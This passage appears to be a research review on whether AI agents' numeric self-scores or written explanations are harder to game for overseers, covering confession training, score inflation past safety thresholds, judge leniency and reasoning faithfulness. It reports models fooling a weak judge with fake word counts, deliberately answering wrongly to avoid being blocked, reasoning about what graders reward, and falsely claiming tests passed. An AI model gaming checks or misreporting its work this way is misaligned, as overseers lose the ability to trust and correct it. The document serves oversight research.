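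When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted to having one when it did, and almost never when it didn't. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98 out of 1. The model admitted to objectives it had been given whether or not it had achieved them. All the objectives came from the prompt, so the result may not extend to goals that a model acquires in training.

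The method has a serious drawback, because it worked well only when the model also learned to produce the false answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original method on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and the trained model got 43% of them wrong. Training on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones lowered the error rate to 11%, but the honesty training then transferred poorly. When a prompt told that model to defend a wrong answer and hide the mistake, it confessed to wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than to right ones, compared with 48 points for the model trained on invented errors. An overseer could use the model trained on invented errors to question an agent about its work, but wouldn't want it to do the work.

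For OpenAI's confessions, the separate reports mentioned earlier, the model is prompted after it answers to list every instruction it should have followed, say whether it complied with each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

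The 4.4% rate of unadmitted violations is a share of all tests. The model failed to admit 11% of its violations if it broke instructions in 40% of the tests, but 44% if it broke them in only 10%. In nearly all of these failures, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake, and rewarding honesty can't make a model report a violation it hasn't detected.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to fool the judge of its confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit the violation in nearly 100% of the cases with one.

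In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. On a hard task, cheating may succeed 50% of the time and honest work only 10%, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can point to exactly what it did wrong, which even a weak judge can usually confirm, so honesty earns more. This depends on the violation being easy to verify once it is pointed out. If the judge accepted 90% of denials and could confirm only 80% of admissions, training would favour denial.

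One of their later results shows that a model can accurately admit what it did without revealing why. In a test where a high score would have prevented the model's deployment, it sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the high score.

### Did confession training improve honesty?

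Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's confession training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. In his view, self-report training makes a model more honest only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. OpenAI trained confessions in its ordinary environments, where the model was probably confessing honestly already. Marks suspects that the trained model writes more thorough reports instead. His own group's training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five test settings, three of which used models trained to lie. The group also tried to create a special output reserved for honest statements, but it worked no better than training the model to be honest in general.

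OpenAI's researchers accepted part of this. Boaz Barak agreed that the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour rather than dishonest reports, and that the model confessed quite well before any training. Gabriel Wu added that a check of the untrained model found no deliberate omissions. But Wu pointed to the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to deceive a judge without being taught to, yet still became more candid in its confessions. He also argued that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes.

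The researchers had not repeated the word-count experiment without the confession reward, which would have helped to settle the question. Wu expected the confessions to be much less accurate without the reward, while Marks thought they might improve anyway as the model learned to cheat. A more thorough report is valuable to an overseer whatever the cause. The disagreement matters most when an agent has a reason to hide a problem, since thoroughness alone wouldn't make the agent disclose it.

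A reader of Barak and colleagues' post warned that when a fault is hard for people to see, a model may report what a human checker would have said, that everything looks fine. Checking that report takes as much work as checking the original answer, so a judge can't easily reward the truth. Another reader replied that models may already tend to report honestly, and that training can strengthen this tendency even with imperfect rewards. The counterargument was that errors consistently favouring the human checker's view would not cancel out as random errors would.

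Unlike a confession, a low self-score can still prevent the agent's plan from running. To give scores the same protection, developers would have to reward their accuracy separately and keep them from influencing which plan runs during training.

### When a score decides what goes ahead

Suppose an agent scores its own plans for safety, and software blocks any plan that scores below 8. In training, the agent earns 1 for completing a task and nothing otherwise. It gives a certain plan a 7 on half its runs and an 8 on the other half, and the plan works 60% of the time when it isn't blocked. Runs with a 7 earn nothing and runs with an 8 earn 0.6 on average, so training makes 8s more common, as it would if it rewarded scores of 8 or more directly.

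Selection can favour high scores even if the model isn't trained. If the agent may rescore a blocked plan, an unsafe plan with a 20% chance of scoring 8 on each attempt has a 67% chance of scoring 8 at least once in five attempts. Developers who compare several prompts and keep the one with which the agent completes the most tasks may also be choosing the one that produces the most generous scores.

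A threshold doesn't have to encourage inflated scores. It does in the example because a failed plan is no worse for the agent than a blocked one, so the agent always gains by getting past the block. Suppose the score is a stated chance of success and the threshold is 80%. If the agent gains one point for a success, loses four for a failure, and gets none for a blocked plan, it gains on average by going ahead only when the real chance is above 80%. It then has no reason to overstate the chance of a 60% plan to get it past the threshold. But it also has no reason to state 60% rather than 20%, since the software blocks the plan either way.

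*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) contains a result that suggests a remedy. A system acts when the stated confidence c reaches a threshold t, and then earns 1 − t for a success and −t for a failure. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the payoff is:

cy − c²/2

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so an honest report maximises it. With a 60% chance of success, reporting 60% earns 0.18 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.10. An overseer who drew a random threshold for each training task and penalised failures in this way would therefore give the agent a reason to state the exact probability.

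This works for success because somebody can see whether the move worked. For safety, the overseer would also need to detect the harm. If plan B exposes customer records and nobody notices, training treats it as a success and rewards the model for the score of 8 that let the plan through.

### Models that know how their scores are used

Scores can become inflated in any of these ways even if the agent doesn't understand what its scores do. Africa and Ting predict that more capable models might also inflate their scores deliberately, to influence human trust, deployment or later training, even if the scores never affect a reward directly. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

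Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Context Over Content*, telling judge models what their verdicts would lead to. Three judges assessed 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, with and without an added sentence about the consequences for the model that had written them. One version of the sentence said low scores would lead to retraining, another said they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third said high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or didn't change. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 23.3% of one set of borderline answers unsafe when told about deployment, down from 33.1% without the sentence. A keyword search of its reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

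Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment sentence to make the judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would put many people at risk. The leniency would make sense if the judges tended to favour the model under review, because a favourable verdict helps it in all three cases. But the shift didn't grow with the stakes. On the same answers, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell by 7.1 points for retraining and only 2.3 for shutdown. The study also had no control with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so adding any sentence may explain some of the change. The judges were assessing other models' answers, with nothing at stake for themselves.

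Some evidence also suggests that a model can act on what it has learned about its graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) implanted the belief that the graders used in training preferred double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In one run, a model that had learned to exploit its graders recalled their preference, although the prompt didn't mention it, and reasoned, "So RLVR grading should reward this." (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.) Because this model had already been trained to cheat, the example is weak evidence of how common such reasoning is in ordinary agents.

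To inflate its scores deliberately, an agent would have to know the threshold, understand that its score decides whether the plan runs, and raise the score for that reason. These experiments cover some of these steps, but none of them told an agent that its own plans would be blocked below a certain score. An overseer could test for this by having the agent score the same set of plans in separate conversations. One version would say that the software blocks plans below 8, another that it blocks plans below 6, and a third would contain an unrelated rule of the same length. If plans that usually get a 7 start getting an 8 only when the threshold is 8, the threshold is affecting the scores. An agent that learned the threshold in training might inflate its scores in all three versions, so the overseer should also compare them with scores from before that training.

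## Are numbers harder to game than prose?

Instead of scoring its plans, the server agent could explain its choice in writing. It might write that it chose plan B because running both servers for a week makes a mistake easy to undo. An agent games a score or an explanation by giving one that satisfies the overseer without being faithful or accurate, whether it does so deliberately or because training rewarded it.

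A direct test would reward a model for misleading an overseer, once through scores and once through prose, and compare how often the overseer noticed. Researchers have mostly measured how faithful each kind of report is when the model has little reason to mislead, which is weaker evidence. The two formats can be equally faithful under those conditions. In Freedman and Toni's study, the reasons the model named and the factors it scored highest each matched the factor that drove its decision about 61% of the time. Because such studies don't directly test gaming, the case for either format has to rest partly on argument.

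### What an overseer can check

A table of scores with fixed weights usually gives an overseer more to test than a sentence does. The server table implies that the agent would switch to A if B's safety score fell from 9 to 8. "I chose B because it is safer" doesn't specify how much safety B could lose before A became the better plan, so it fits almost any later choice. An overseer can also collect scores from hundreds of decisions and use a program to compare them with the agent's choices.

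An agent can write a 9 as easily as a 6, and neither score comes with a reason. A table of scores covers only the criteria in its columns. If there is no column for run time, an agent that favours fast plans has nowhere to record that preference, whereas in prose it could mention speed without being asked. Prose can also contain claims that the overseer can check, such as that last night's backup restored correctly. However, the agent can leave speed out of its prose too, and a fluent account may persuade an overseer who would have questioned a bare 9.

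These are arguments rather than empirical results. Their strength depends on how often a hidden influence shows up in an agent's choices and how often the agent's prose mentions it.

### When a log of scores exposes a hidden driver

Suppose the agent always picks the fastest plan, whatever its table shows, and the overseer has only a log of scores and choices. A decision reveals this behaviour only if the fastest plan does not have the highest total. If the fastest plan also has the highest total in 90% of decisions, and the decisions are independent, the probability that none of n decisions reveals it is 0.9ⁿ, or about 35% for ten decisions. The overseer needs 29 decisions to bring that probability below 5%. If the fastest plan has the highest total 99% of the time, the overseer needs 299.

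A single departure from the table is weak evidence of a hidden driver, because an agent without one will sometimes depart from its table too. Suppose random variation makes such an agent depart from its table in 5% of decisions, and makes the speed-driven agent miss the fastest plan in 5% of decisions. The speed-driven agent then departs from its table in 14% of decisions (5% of the 90% where speed and the totals agree, plus 95% of the 10% where they conflict). An overseer would need a little over 70 decisions for an 80% chance of distinguishing 14% from 5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

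The overseer can save time by constructing the cases. If the fastest plan has a lower total in half of the test decisions, the chance that ten of them contain no revealing case falls to 0.1%. To construct such cases, the overseer must already suspect speed or vary many features at once, as in the regression experiments described earlier.

The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't adjust its scores to suit its choice. If it does, or if code always picks the plan with the highest total, even a log of 10,000 decisions will contain no revealing case. The overseer then has to find out whether run time affects the scores, for example by changing a plan's run time and having the agent score it again.

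Real hidden drivers can be much harder to catch than this one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) had models decide on pairs of applications that differed in one feature. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. If every changed decision went in that direction, the decision would change in 3.7% of pairs, and there would be a 69% chance of seeing no change in ten pairs. The researchers used 2,500 applications.

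Claude's written reasoning did little to reveal the influence of religion in this case. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, Claude called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio too high in one version and decided in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A numeric affordability score could have hidden the influence just as well by moving from 5 to 7.

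An overseer doesn't always have to guess in advance what influences a model's output. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model read a sample of 30 inputs and propose features that might matter. Testing these features revealed some influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. Models often did cite what influenced them. For features that went uncited in at least one model, 83% of the other feature-model pairs were excluded because the model's reasoning cited the feature.

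### Does written reasoning mention the driver?

The usual test is whether a model's reasoning mentions a planted hint that changed its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints can sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In a 2025 study led by Yanda Chen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

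*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, using the same 10,276 cases as the classifier comparison described earlier. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure, but Young used more explicit hints, so the model may not have become more forthcoming.

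Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. If agents behave similarly, an agent that sticks with plan B because it recommended B last week will often not mention that reason.

It also matters which text the overseer reads. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so many may just have been brief.

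An agent usually learns more from files and messages than from the user's instructions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects what a model discloses. They gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political leanings or other preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

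All 15 models disclosed this decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary. So if the server agent finds a manager's email complaining about slow migrations, its reasoning is less likely to disclose the influence than if the user had asked for speed.

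Instructions didn't reliably fix this. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap between tools and user messages only slightly. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed preferences in user messages without disclosing that they had.

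Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helped an overseer, which is closer to this report's question. GPT-5.6 Luna read each exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how far the model had tailored its answer. With the reasoning, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73. That was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than without the reasoning when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably higher when the preference came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained slightly more (0.020 to 0.027), so prose may help weak overseers more than strong ones.

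### Forms with no room for "I don't know"

Sometimes the honest report is that the agent can't judge. In prose it can always write this, but a score table may not have a place for it. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the difference by asking 13 models questions that they could not answer from what they had. In one task, a model had to describe the public's reaction to a social media post, but it saw only the number of likes and replies and none of the replies themselves. It answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form whose required fields had no such option. These are the rates of invented answers for six of the models:

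| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of format most clearly. In a second task, about a customer whose call had no transcript, it chose the customer's mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented the quotation the same form required, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. When the transcript was available, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

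The option to decline worked for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but the open models mostly didn't use it. In a further test, software forced five open models to produce valid forms, with the option still available. In 200 trials, they never used it in the fields that required them to invent something, but they used it 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was.

The 100% figure makes the evidence against numbers look stronger than it is. When a form allows no honest answer, a model can only leave it unfilled or fill it in dishonestly, so the last column mainly shows which models will break a format. Most models also invented answers in prose, with ten of the 13 doing so in at least 65% of their prose replies. The large change between prose and required fields comes mainly from one model. Usman is also a single independent researcher who used two narrow, template-based tasks, and the fields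 held categories, lists and quotations, never numeric scores.

Still, a safety column that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10 is a required field of this kind, and invented scores would look the same as real ones. Suppose the agent can't judge the safety of 40 plans out of 100 and gives them all an 8. If it also gives an 8 to half of the other 60, then 40 of the 70 plans with an 8 would have a score based on nothing. Adding a "can't assess" option is an easy fix, but the overseer should test whether the agent uses it by including some plans with the relevant facts removed.

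Another comparison suggests that structured formats don't always have large effects. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed eight models' decisions on loans, grade appeals and medical triage when the rules made the stories irrelevant. The stories changed the approval rate by −0.8 percentage points when models answered in free text and by −0.5 points when they answered in JSON, a format with labelled fields. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The test compared the stories' effect in each format but didn't check whether each case got the same decision in both. The rules also left models much less room for judgment than choosing a server plan does.

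A structured format can also change the content of an answer. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), models give more similar answers to open requests such as "Name a tree" when they must reply in a structured format. If scores behave the same way, they will reveal less about an individual agent than its prose would. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports a few cases where structure improved accuracy, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast doing 4% to 13% better on logic puzzles, apparently because the template helped them work through the steps. These gains in accuracy don't necessarily mean that structure makes a model's reports more honest.

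How an overseer asks for a number also matters. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the correlation with behaviour was +0.22 when models chose which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct self-report. However, side-by-side comparison can also increase self-preference when models judge their own work.

### Explanations that convince more than they inform

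People may gain more confidence from an explanation than it justifies. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

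Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in an explanation. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. A vivid sentence about how easily plan B can be undone could mislead an overseer in the same way.

Models seem to make better use of explanations, judging by the gains described earlier from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. That study also looked at what the most misleading explanations had in common. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex or race did not. This suggests that an explanation can be wrong without any gaming, since the models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the main criteria and showed little sign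 of hiding a bias.

Requiring a model to give reasons can make its explanations look better but match its behaviour less closely. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten older open models classify a text and then make a small edit meant to reverse their own classification. If the edit worked, the model had correctly identified something that mattered to its decision. When the models first had to name the key evidence, their edits overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked, but reversed the classification less often. This suggests that a required "reasons" column could make a plan table more convincing but less faithful. It doesn't show that numbers are better, because both conditions used prose.

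Agents' reports on finished work are easier to check, because the software keeps its own log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so any readable summary would omit most of the actions. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from how the two measures were built, since both used the same log. The researchers do not claim that the agents meant to mislead.

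The logs showed that some claims were plainly unsupported. One report said that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. A reliability score of 9 could have rested on the same mistake, but it would have given the overseer no specific claim to check.

Checking prose at scale is harder than this example suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts with a person's on 99 claims that simple rules could not match to the log. The model accepted 66 and the person only 36. An overseer who relies on a second model to check an agent's explanations may therefore accept many claims that the log doesn't support.

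### Which format to use, and when to use both

Numbers should be harder to game than prose when the overseer has many decisions to compare, can vary the plans, and saves the scores before the agent chooses. To hide a preference for speed, for example, the agent would then have to bias its scores consistently across all the test cases. When the overseer sees only one decision and can't check its outcome, numbers are probably easier to game than prose, because the agent only has to write a high score.

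Prose should be harder to game than a score when it makes specific claims about events in a log that the agent can't edit. OpenAI's researchers made a similar argument for confessions, which is that even a weak judge can usually confirm a violation once the model points to it. Prose about motives lacks this advantage because no log records whether the agent "prioritised safety". The overseer would need experiments to check that claim, as it would to check a score.

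These conditions rest on argument and on studies of faithfulness, mostly in models that had no incentive to deceive. Training could make either format less reliable, as it did when models learned to inflate their own grades or to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length.

Using both formats helps only if they fail in different cases. In the earlier example, there was a 35% chance that ten decisions would include no revealing case. If the agent's prose also mentions speed in one decision out of ten, independently of everything else, the chance that neither the scores nor the prose reveals that speed played a part falls to about 12%. If the agent never mentions speed, the chance stays at 35%. Young found that models consistently mentioned some kinds of hint less often than others, which suggests that omissions are partly systematic. The real benefit is therefore probably smaller than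 the drop from 35% to 12%.

The overseer should also collect the score table and the explanation separately. An agent that writes both in the same reply will probably make them agree, so their agreement adds little evidence. In a separate conversation, the overseer could show the agent the same plans without the scores and ask what change would make it choose differently. If the agent says it would drop plan A were A to take a week, it has named a factor that the table omits, and the overseer can lengthen A's run time to see whether the choice changes.
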